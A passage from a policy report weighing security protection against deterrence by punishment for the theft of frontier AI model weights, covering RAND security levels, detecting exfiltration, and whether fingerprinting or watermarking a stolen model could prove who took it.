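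The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the strategy first for importance among 68 projects, narrowly ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI developers. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society could rate each project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to points, so that a 5 became 100, a 4 became 10, a 3 became 1, a 2 became 0 and a 1 became minus 10. The strategy averaged 46.89 points, and sharing intelligence averaged 46.75.

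The original ratings can be worked out from these averages. Nine people must have rated the strategy, with four giving it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.0. Sharing intelligence averaged about 4.3. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model is running, averaged about 4.4. The strategy therefore scored lower on the original scale than confidential computing, a leading form of protection, and came first because the conversion counts top marks so heavily.

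Some co-authors have a financial interest in the agenda. Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits the security of AI developers, and Lahav and Omer Nevo own part of it. Lahav already worked there at the time of RAND's 2024 report, when the company was called Pattern Labs. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclose that their companies could profit from the recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and agents, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the study. Neither company would obviously profit from a deterrence strategy, so these interests would more likely bias the agenda towards protection.

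### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers it should usually stop. A company has to meet all the lower levels before it can claim a higher one.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
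| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, decoys for intruders, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| 5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

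RAND based the levels on published guidance and interviews with more than 30 experts, and offers them as a rough guide for security teams.

It also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Attackers can run their own code on the developer's machines, steal passwords, break the system that controls access, or get around it by finding a less secure copy. They can exploit weaknesses in AI software, or get data from a disconnected network by picking up signals its equipment leaks. They can also enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee.

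Hackers and spies have already used most of these methods against other targets. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for attackers in levels 4 and 5, so a company that has defended itself only against criminals may never have considered them. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so even perfect encryption does little good if an engineer with access to the file is working for a foreign government.

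The hardware limits in level 4 rely on the model file being large. When APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation, it averaged about 250 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a two-terabyte model would take three months to copy. A limit of 25 kilobytes a second would stretch this to two and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Some of the experts considered such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate use. The concern about legitimate use has some basis, because a busy AI service has to send its customers a great deal of text.

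At Level 5, an AI company would keep its weights, apart from the copies that serve customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Even authorised staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room. The company would develop its own hardware and software or get them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it would search for unknown flaws in its systems before attackers found them. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

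The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights would stay in enclaves, each inside a single building with a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers would require encrypted disks or similar media, which might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Developers would also need chips with security features that current chips lack and that take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without the government's help.

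### Where the leading developers stand

Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's 4 December report. It quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that neither fully meets level 3.

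Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in August Anthropic had reported that its own security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders and state hackers using previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said no frontier developer was secure enough against them.

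There has been some progress since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reported that no company met level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (mid-2026) puts the leading developers broadly at that level. It adds that Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which is a level 4 measure, and that it limits outgoing data, though not yet in hardware. AI companies have also been hiring from American intelligence agencies, as Constantin reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). Other developers may be much further behind, since some have made no public commitments on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

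Even organisations with far more experience of espionage get hacked. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes the suspected use of an AI tool called Artex to break into several American agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Those networks may have fallen well short of level 5, so this does not show that level 5 would fail. But some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced attackers, while others thought level 3 would stop everyone. Nobody has built a level 5 system for a frontier model, so it is hard to say who is right.

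### Cost, time and political will

Writing a deterrence strategy takes much less effort than rebuilding a data centre. Gekker and colleagues estimated each project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its importance by the effort it required, and lowered the scores of projects that others were already pursuing. The deterrence strategy scored 0.18, compared with 0.02 for confidential computing and 0.03 for a tamper-proof hardware module for storing and using weights.

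These figures make punishment look better than it is, because the project was only to clarify the government's position. Carrying out the threat could cost far more if China responded by cutting off minerals or penalising American companies. Some protective work also scored much higher than the strategy, including methods for auditing developers' security, which scored 1.74.

The government would decide whether to punish a state for theft, and that state's retaliation could hurt many other American industries. Developers would pay for most of the protection. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that better security could be very expensive for them, although money is probably not the main obstacle for a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March. A bigger obstacle is that researchers work more slowly when they can't easily use the models they study, while competitors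 with weaker security are not slowed. A developer also still has its model after a theft, so it bears only part of the loss and has reason to spend less on security than the country would want.

The government could publish a declaration fairly quickly, since it would need no new technology, but other countries would have reason to doubt it until the United States had punished somebody. Level 5 security is unlikely before 2028. RAND advises companies that need high security within a few years to start on the slowest measures immediately, while still completing the lower levels. Until those measures are ready, the threat of punishment may be the main thing discouraging a state from a determined attempt.

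Protection requires less political courage at the moment of an attack, because once a company has isolated its weights, nobody has to decide whether to offend China to keep them safe. But someone first has to make the company isolate them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act already obliges developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to protect those models from theft. The accompanying code of practice calls for access controls, encryption and simulated attacks, but leaves companies to define their own security goals in light of foreseeable threats.

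Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the American companies could do much more and should have to. Another RAND report describes ways to achieve this, including government-enforced standards, a programme to approve developers for federal use, and certification by an industry body. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign in mid-2026 that the American government would force companies to act. The government has therefore been reluctant to require protection as well as to punish theft, but regulating an American company does not put the trade truce at risk.

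### Noticing a theft in time

Copying terabytes of weights takes a while, so a developer that notices the theft early can cut off the thief's access before the copy is complete. After that, the most the developer can do is help identify the thief.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview available through it for about two. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out. This was unauthorised use of a model rather than theft of its weights, but it shows that a company can respond quickly to a problem it was slow to notice. In two weeks, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model at less than two megabytes a second.

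Several of RAND's measures would help both to prevent a theft and to identify the thief. Level 3 includes decoys and automated searches for unusual behaviour. Level 4 adds hardware that protects the monitoring logs, which makes it harder for an intruder to erase evidence investigators would need. A developer could learn what to look for from government intelligence, which could also help link an intruder to a state.

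Punishment and protection can also conflict. Investigators may learn more about an intruder by watching it for a few weeks than by shutting it out at once. With model weights, it makes sense to shut the intruder out first, because once it has a complete copy, no penalty can recover it.

Detecting a theft helps protect model weights even when nobody can identify the thief, because the developer can still stop the copying. However, Baliga and colleagues showed that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender cannot tell who launched them.

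### A state that badly wants the weights

Some states may value the weights of a frontier model far more than the thief in the earlier example, who gained 100 from the theft and lost 400 if punished. If a state gained 1,000, a penalty of 400 would not deter it, even if punishment were certain. The United States would need to impose a penalty of more than 1,000, which might also badly damage the US economy. Gekker and colleagues want penalties to remain proportionate, partly to avoid escalation, which would limit how large a penalty the United States could impose.

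Protection can work even against a thief that no acceptable penalty would deter. If security stops nine attempts in ten, it does so however much the thief wants the weights. It also works against criminals and against states that nobody suspects, and it needs no proof of who was responsible. This is the best argument for protection, and it is particularly strong for weights because a theft cannot be undone.

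However, a state that values the weights at 1,000 will not give up after one failure. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the state has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The best case for punishment is that it could deter those repeated attempts. With a one-in-ten chance of success, each attempt is worth 100 to the thief on average. If the United States identified the culprit 70 per cent of the time and punished it in 40 per cent of those cases, the expected penalty would be 112, enough to deter each attempt. Without the better security, the same penalty would fall far short of the gain of 1,000, and the state would keep trying if there were no penalty. The combination works only if the United States punishes failed attempts as well as successful ones, which may be difficult when the victim has lost nothing.

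The threat of punishment can also cover secrets other than the weights. A state that cannot get the weights may look for the methods that developers used to train them. In another report, RAND identifies 44 ways to steal such "algorithmic insights", which it considers harder to protect than weights because they are spread around a company instead of stored in one file. The threat of punishment would therefore still be useful even if the weights had level 5 security.

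Combining the two approaches would mean deciding what developers and the government owe each other. Gekker and colleagues want the strategy to define the companies' obligations and the government's commitments to help them. Without obligations, a company might rely on the government's threats and spend less on its own security. The government could promise to punish only thefts from companies that had reached an agreed level of security, but this would show foreign states which companies they could steal from without being punished. It would be better to require that level of security by law and threaten to punish theft from any company.

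## What proof of weight theft would add

Suppose an American developer discovers that someone has copied a model's weights from one of its data centres. Intelligence agencies suspect China. Eight months later, a Chinese company starts selling a surprisingly good model, and the developer tests it and finds the stolen model's fingerprint. Even after such a lucky find, the US government could not tell from the match who broke in, and the match might not make punishment any more likely.

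### From the break-in to the match

A developer can tell from its logs that a theft probably took place. The logs might show an unexplained transfer of several terabytes and the account the intruder used, but if the password was stolen, the account does not identify the intruder.

The suspicion of China rests on weaker evidence. The intruder's tools may resemble those of a known Chinese group, and there are few other plausible suspects. If this makes the agencies 90 per cent sure, much of that confidence comes from what they believed before the theft.

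The company's new model adds little evidence of theft until somebody tests it, because the company might have trained it from scratch or distilled it from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say six Chinese companies have distilled American models.

A fingerprint match shows that the Chinese model descends from the American one. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a suspect model as derived from the original if somebody made it by processing the original further, for example by training it more or storing its weights at lower precision. It counts the model as unrelated if somebody trained it independently from scratch. A good fingerprint survives the processing and never appears in an unrelated model.

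The match does not show how the company got the weights. Chinese intelligence may have stolen them and passed them on. The company may have hired the hackers or bribed one of the developer's employees. It may have bought the weights from criminals or from another government. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a state could sell a stolen model to other countries for $100 million or more, though he doubts it would be worth that much.

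The possibility of a sale limits how far the match should raise the agencies' confidence. Suppose that if China stole the weights, there is a 20 per cent chance that they reach a Chinese product the developer can test. If somebody else stole them, there is a 2 per cent chance that they reach such a product through a sale. The match is then ten times as likely if China stole the weights as if somebody else did, which raises the agencies' confidence from 90 to almost 99 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent, the agencies would have to lower that 2 per cent to below 0.2 per cent.

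This calculation also assumes that if Chinese hackers stole the weights, the Chinese government ordered the theft. If there is a one-in-five chance that any Chinese hackers involved were working only for the company, the match raises the agencies' confidence that Beijing ordered the theft only from 72 to 79 per cent. The match can't establish who gave the order, because the fingerprint would be the same if the company had acted alone.

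### What kind of match

A developer that can only query a suspect model has to judge it by its answers, but models can answer alike for reasons other than copied weights, including distillation. *DistDNA* (2026), which describes a way to recognise models from their answers, warns that similar answers are not enough to show that somebody copied the weights. It recommends that anyone making a serious accusation also have documents or evidence from the weights themselves, state how uncertain the result is, and give the accused a way to contest it.

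These tests compare the suspect model with a limited collection of known models, so they may identify the wrong ancestor if the true one is missing. An American developer might then accuse a Chinese company of theft when both models had learned from the same third source.

Distillation is the harder problem, because a distilled model learns from the original's outputs without copying its weights. A Chinese company whose model answered like Claude could say that it had distilled Claude, and China's commerce ministry already defends distillation as a common technique. To prove theft, the developer would need evidence that distillation could not explain.

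Comparing the weights directly provides better evidence, because a distilled model has learned its own weights even if it imitates the other model's answers. *SELF* (2025) proposes a test that uses only the weights. It warns that some earlier tests often find a relationship between unrelated models. Others let a dishonest accuser choose inputs that make two unrelated models look alike. An accused company would raise this possibility, since its accuser would usually be a competitor.

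A planted watermark could also show which copy the thief took. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a "forensic" watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that encodes when and where the developer made the copy. Its 128-bit message could identify a particular data centre or server. Calculating the watermark took a tenth of a second. The researchers then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens and could still read the message without error.

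That makes it practical for a developer to put a different watermark in every copy. If the developer gave each server's copy a new watermark every day, a match would narrow the theft to one server and the period after a known date. Investigators could then look at who had access to that server and what tools an intruder had left. Such a watermark might therefore help identify the thief, whereas an ordinary fingerprint only identifies the model. Brown and colleagues also mention that knowing when and where a theft happened would help a developer improve its security.

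However, the watermark would be the same whether the thief kept the file or sold it three times. Brown and colleagues tested it on a single layer of a small model and assumed other layers would behave similarly. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A company preparing a stolen model for sale would probably train it on far more than 1.2 million tokens.

Reading this watermark also requires the suspect model's weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* points out that developers usually have full access to their own models but may only be able to query a suspect model through an online service. The developer in this example could query the Chinese model as a customer, but it couldn't look for the watermark unless the company published the weights or a spy obtained them.

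### How much the penalty would rise

Suppose a full penalty would cause China a loss of 400, as in the earlier examples, and that proof would raise American confidence in China's guilt from 90 to 99.9 per cent. The table compares three ways the United States might decide on the penalty. The last column assumes a 20 per cent chance that anyone can ever test the model.

| How the United States decides | Penalty without proof | Penalty with proof | Expected penalty with a 20 per cent chance of proof |
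|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its confidence | 360 | 400 | 368 |
| Full penalty, but only above 95 per cent | 0 | 400 | 80 |
| Politics rules out any penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is proportional to confidence, proof raises it by 11 per cent, but proof is unlikely, so the expected rise is about 2 per cent. If the United States will punish China only when it is at least 95 per cent sure, proof raises the penalty from nothing to the full amount. If the United States is unwilling to punish China, proof has no effect on the penalty.

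A 20 per cent chance of proof would not change the decision of a thief that gains 100 from the weights. A proportional penalty would already deter the theft, because the expected penalty would be 360. With a 95 per cent threshold, the chance of proof would raise the expected penalty from zero to 80, which is still less than the gain. The chance of testing the model would have to be above 25 per cent to deter the theft.

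Proof is therefore most valuable to a government that is willing to punish China but not quite sure enough to act. In the example from Baliga and colleagues in which the defender needs to be 75 per cent sure, a government that was already 90 per cent sure would retaliate without the match. A government that wanted to be 95 per cent sure that Beijing had *ordered* the theft would not retaliate even after the match, because its confidence would reach only 79 per cent.

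*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023), a survey experiment on cyber and physical attacks, offers some evidence that the public cares about certainty. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, but it was lower when the culprit was uncertain or the attack was discovered late. A fingerprint match would make the public more certain who stole the weights, but it might come months or years after the theft, when people would be less inclined to retaliate.

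Officials have more to consider than the public does. After the OPM and Salt Typhoon intrusions, they had little doubt that China was responsible, and more proof would not have changed their reasons for holding back. One of those reasons, concern for relations with Beijing, also delayed the Entity List additions. These cases fit the last row of the table better than the first two rows.

### When China would be blamed anyway

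Proof may have another use if the United States suspects China so readily that it would blame China whether or not China had stolen anything.

Suppose China would gain 100 from stealing the weights, and the United States imposes a penalty of 360 whenever it suspects China. Even if China does not steal them, it might come under suspicion because of another thief or a false alarm. If the chance of this is 10 per cent, not stealing reduces China's expected penalty by 324, well above the gain from stealing. If the chance is 90 per cent, not stealing reduces the expected penalty by only 36, so China is better off stealing the weights.

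In the second case, waiting for proof would give China more reason to hold back. China would face an average penalty of 80 if it had stolen the weights and none if it hadn't, because then no Chinese model would match. That difference is still less than the gain from the theft, but more than twice the difference that punishment on suspicion would make.

The chance of false blame is probably much nearer 10 per cent for a penalty that follows a particular theft, because few others could steal frontier weights. It is higher for general restrictions on Chinese technology, which Washington may keep tightening even if no theft occurs. Proof could distinguish a penalty for theft from these restrictions by letting the United States impose one that China would avoid if it did not steal. But proof cannot completely clear China if it is innocent. If a Chinese model does not match the stolen one, that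 shows only that this model is not a copy, and China cannot prove that no closed government network is running the stolen weights.

### Whether anyone could test the model

The 20 per cent chance of testing the model is an invented figure, and the real one would depend largely on what the thief did with the model. The chance would be high if the thief sold it, but close to zero if the thief used it only on a closed network, unless a spy got hold of a copy.

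Banerjee argues that a state would probably keep a stolen model hidden. He thinks a country such as Russia would make no money by selling access, because it has too few AI chips to compete with OpenAI on price. He thinks a state would gain more by stealing an unreleased model and secretly using it to speed up AI research, which could help a country that was behind catch up much faster. He also thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because public knowledge of the theft would harm it diplomatically.

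On this view, a fingerprint would rarely prove that a state stole a model, because a state that knew the developer could test the model would not publish it or sell access to it.

His point about profits applies better to Russia than to China. Chinese companies have large cloud businesses and rent chips abroad, and American developers restrict access to their services from China, so a stolen model would face less American competition there. A Chinese company might also be tempted to use a better model to compete with other Chinese companies. A testable copy is therefore more likely if a company ends up with the weights than if an army does, and whoever stole them may not control how many people receive a copy.

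The diplomatic consequences are less certain than Banerjee suggests. China suffered little for the intrusions that the United States blamed on it after 2015. But stealing a frontier model might provoke a stronger reaction, and Chinese officials could reasonably prefer not to risk it.

### Meeting legal thresholds

Most of the penalties available to the United States require far less than 99.9 per cent certainty. Eichensehr explains in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that American sanctions require a reasonable basis and indictments require probable cause. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt only if a case reaches trial.

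A government that was 90 per cent sure of China's guilt might still be unable to charge anybody, because strong suspicion of a country is not probable cause against a particular army officer. The match would help by identifying a company that had the weights, and could support sanctions under the law that the State Department used against Linwei Ding's company and its backers. The company identified by the match could still argue that it had bought the model in good faith.

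International law requires stronger evidence for the most serious accusations. According to Eichensehr, the International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide. Scholars think a state that uses force in self-defence needs clear and convincing evidence of an armed attack. Weight theft falls into neither category, and the standard of proof for less serious offences is unsettled.

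The larger legal obstacle is that the theft may not break international law. A state that has suffered an unlawful act can take countermeasures, which are responses that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. It therefore needs to know which state that is. But Eichensehr notes that international law is generally understood not to prohibit espionage. If stealing weights counts as espionage, even perfect proof of who did it would not justify countermeasures. The United States could still expel diplomats or restrict trade where its treaties allow, because these responses don't require a prior unlawful act.

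Proof would therefore help a case against a company more than one against China. It could also matter in a civil lawsuit, where an American court would usually require only that the claim be more likely true than not. Brown and colleagues list legal remedies among the uses of their watermark. A developer could sue without waiting for the White House to decide that a dispute with China was worthwhile.

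### Persuading other governments

Close allies often accept an American accusation without seeing the evidence. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony hack, Britain's foreign secretary condemned the attack the same day. In February 2020 the Czech foreign ministry condemned Russian cyberattacks on Georgia. It admitted it lacked the main forensic evidence but said it had no reason to doubt its allies. Eichensehr uses this example to show that "trust us" accusations can work, but only among allies.

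She argues that international law should require accusers to publish enough evidence for others to check, for example by repeating the analysis or combining the evidence with their own information. She compares the amount of evidence needed to a "verifiable preponderance", meaning enough to show that the accusation is more likely true than not, in a form that others can confirm. In 2020 the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands all maintained that the law did not require them to publish evidence.

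By this standard, a government that is 90 per cent sure already has enough evidence. But it lacks evidence that others can check, because its confidence may come from intercepted messages or a spy. A match with a model on public sale could provide that evidence without exposing either source, since anybody could buy access to the model and repeat the test. Eichensehr accepts that protecting intelligence sources sometimes justifies silence, but points out that private companies have published detailed evidence without using such sources.

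A test that uses a secret passphrase is harder to repeat once the passphrase is public, because the suspected company can stop its model from responding to it. The developer would need to plant several passphrases, or let a trusted laboratory run the test before announcing the result. Comparing weights would require both models' files, and neither company would want to give its own to a foreign government. An independent laboratory could compare them confidentially, but only if it could get the suspect model.

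A test that others could repeat would matter most to countries that might buy the Chinese model and don't fully trust either side. If their companies refused to buy it, the thief would earn less, whatever Washington did. But the test would show only whether the model was derived from the American one. Those countries would still have to trust American intelligence about the hackers or gather their own.

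Allies are more likely to hold back because they don't want to endanger their trade with China than because they doubt the accusation. Proof might still make it harder for them to refuse to join in a penalty, particularly if the stolen model competed with their own companies' products.

An accusation may also influence countries that are not involved. Eichensehr points out that a victim has to name the culprit publicly to deter other states. A third country with capable hackers that sees a stolen model publicly matched to the original might learn that developers can recognise stolen models, but it might also learn to keep any models it steals hidden.

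A few successful matches could raise expectations too high. Eichensehr describes a possible "cyber CSI effect", named after the claim that television crime dramas make jurors expect elaborate forensic evidence. Detailed reports from security companies may lead people to expect the same detail from governments. If fingerprints became the normal evidence of weight theft, an accusation based on network logs would seem weak, even when nobody outside the thief's network could test the model.

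### Making denial costly

Proof makes it harder for a state to deny what it did, but does not rule out denial. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about who committed an act from the culprit's ability to deny responsibility. Iran denied attacking Saudi oil facilities in 2019 despite video evidence. A state can keep some political distance from an act by having someone else carry it out, even if everyone knows the state is connected to them.

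A fingerprint match would rule out some denials. The Chinese company could no longer claim that it had trained the model from scratch, and a comparison of weights would rule out distillation. The company could still say that it had bought the weights or that the developer had rigged the test, and the Chinese government could say that it knew nothing about any theft.

If the evidence against the company were good enough, Beijing would have to either defend it and share the blame, or punish it and lose a valuable business. Punishing a leading AI company would hurt China far more than arresting a few hackers, as it said it did after the OPM theft, so proof could do damage even if Beijing never admitted anything. But Beijing would face this choice only if a company had put the model where others could test it.

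Sukin and Hedgecock also tested how deniability affects the response to an attack. They asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to imagine an attack that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it used either weapons or a cyberattack. The cadets then chose among a military strike, a cyber operation, a non-military measure such as sanctions, and no response.

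When an attack was more deniable, the cadets were more likely to escalate the conflict, but they chose less intense responses. If officials reacted to weight theft in the same way, removing China's deniability would make them favour a heavier penalty. This would help deterrence, but the threat would also carry more risk.

The comparison is loose. The cadets were reacting to bloodshed rather than a stolen file, and they did not have to worry about Chinese mineral exports. Part of the finding on escalation may also come from how the researchers counted it, because a cyberattack by insurgents leaves much more room for a stronger response than an armed attack by a national army does. The finding that clearer responsibility brings heavier retaliation is more relevant to stolen weights, but proof that a company holds the weights would not make the state's responsibility as clear as an attack by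 its own army would.

### Companies that would sell the model

A fingerprint is a much more direct threat to a company that sells a stolen model than to the state behind the theft. The company has to let customers use the model, so the developer can test it for the fingerprint. A match then links the company to the stolen model without anyone having to prove who ordered the break-in.

Suppose a company would gain 40 from selling a stolen model and lose 400 if the United States cut it off from suppliers and foreign customers. If the developer had a 90 per cent chance of proving that the model was derived from its own, the company would hold back as long as the chance of punishment after proof was above 11 per cent. A state that would gain 100 and faced the same loss of 400, but only a 20 per cent chance of proof, would go ahead even if punishment after proof were certain, because its expected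 penalty would be 80.

Even 11 per cent may be too much to expect for a company as important as Alibaba, given Washington's hesitation over DeepSeek. Customers would be freer to act, and a bank in Singapore or Germany might avoid a model that an independent laboratory had identified as stolen, if only because it feared suddenly losing the service or being drawn into a lawsuit. The threat of losing such customers would matter less to a company that sold mainly within China, where buyers might not care about the theft and courts might not help the developer.

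*DistDNA* notes that a false accusation can damage a company's reputation and create legal problems. It would also weaken deterrence, because a company would have less reason to refuse stolen weights if it expected to lose customers either way. A developer should therefore want stronger proof before publicly accusing a competitor than before asking the government to investigate.

Deterring the sale of stolen weights would not necessarily deter the theft. Suppose a state would gain 100 from stealing a model, 60 from using it in secret and 40 from selling it. A reliable fingerprint could stop the sale, but the state would still gain 60. It would abandon the theft only if it expected the other evidence, such as network logs and intelligence, to bring a penalty of more than 60. In the report's first example, the expected penalty was only 28.
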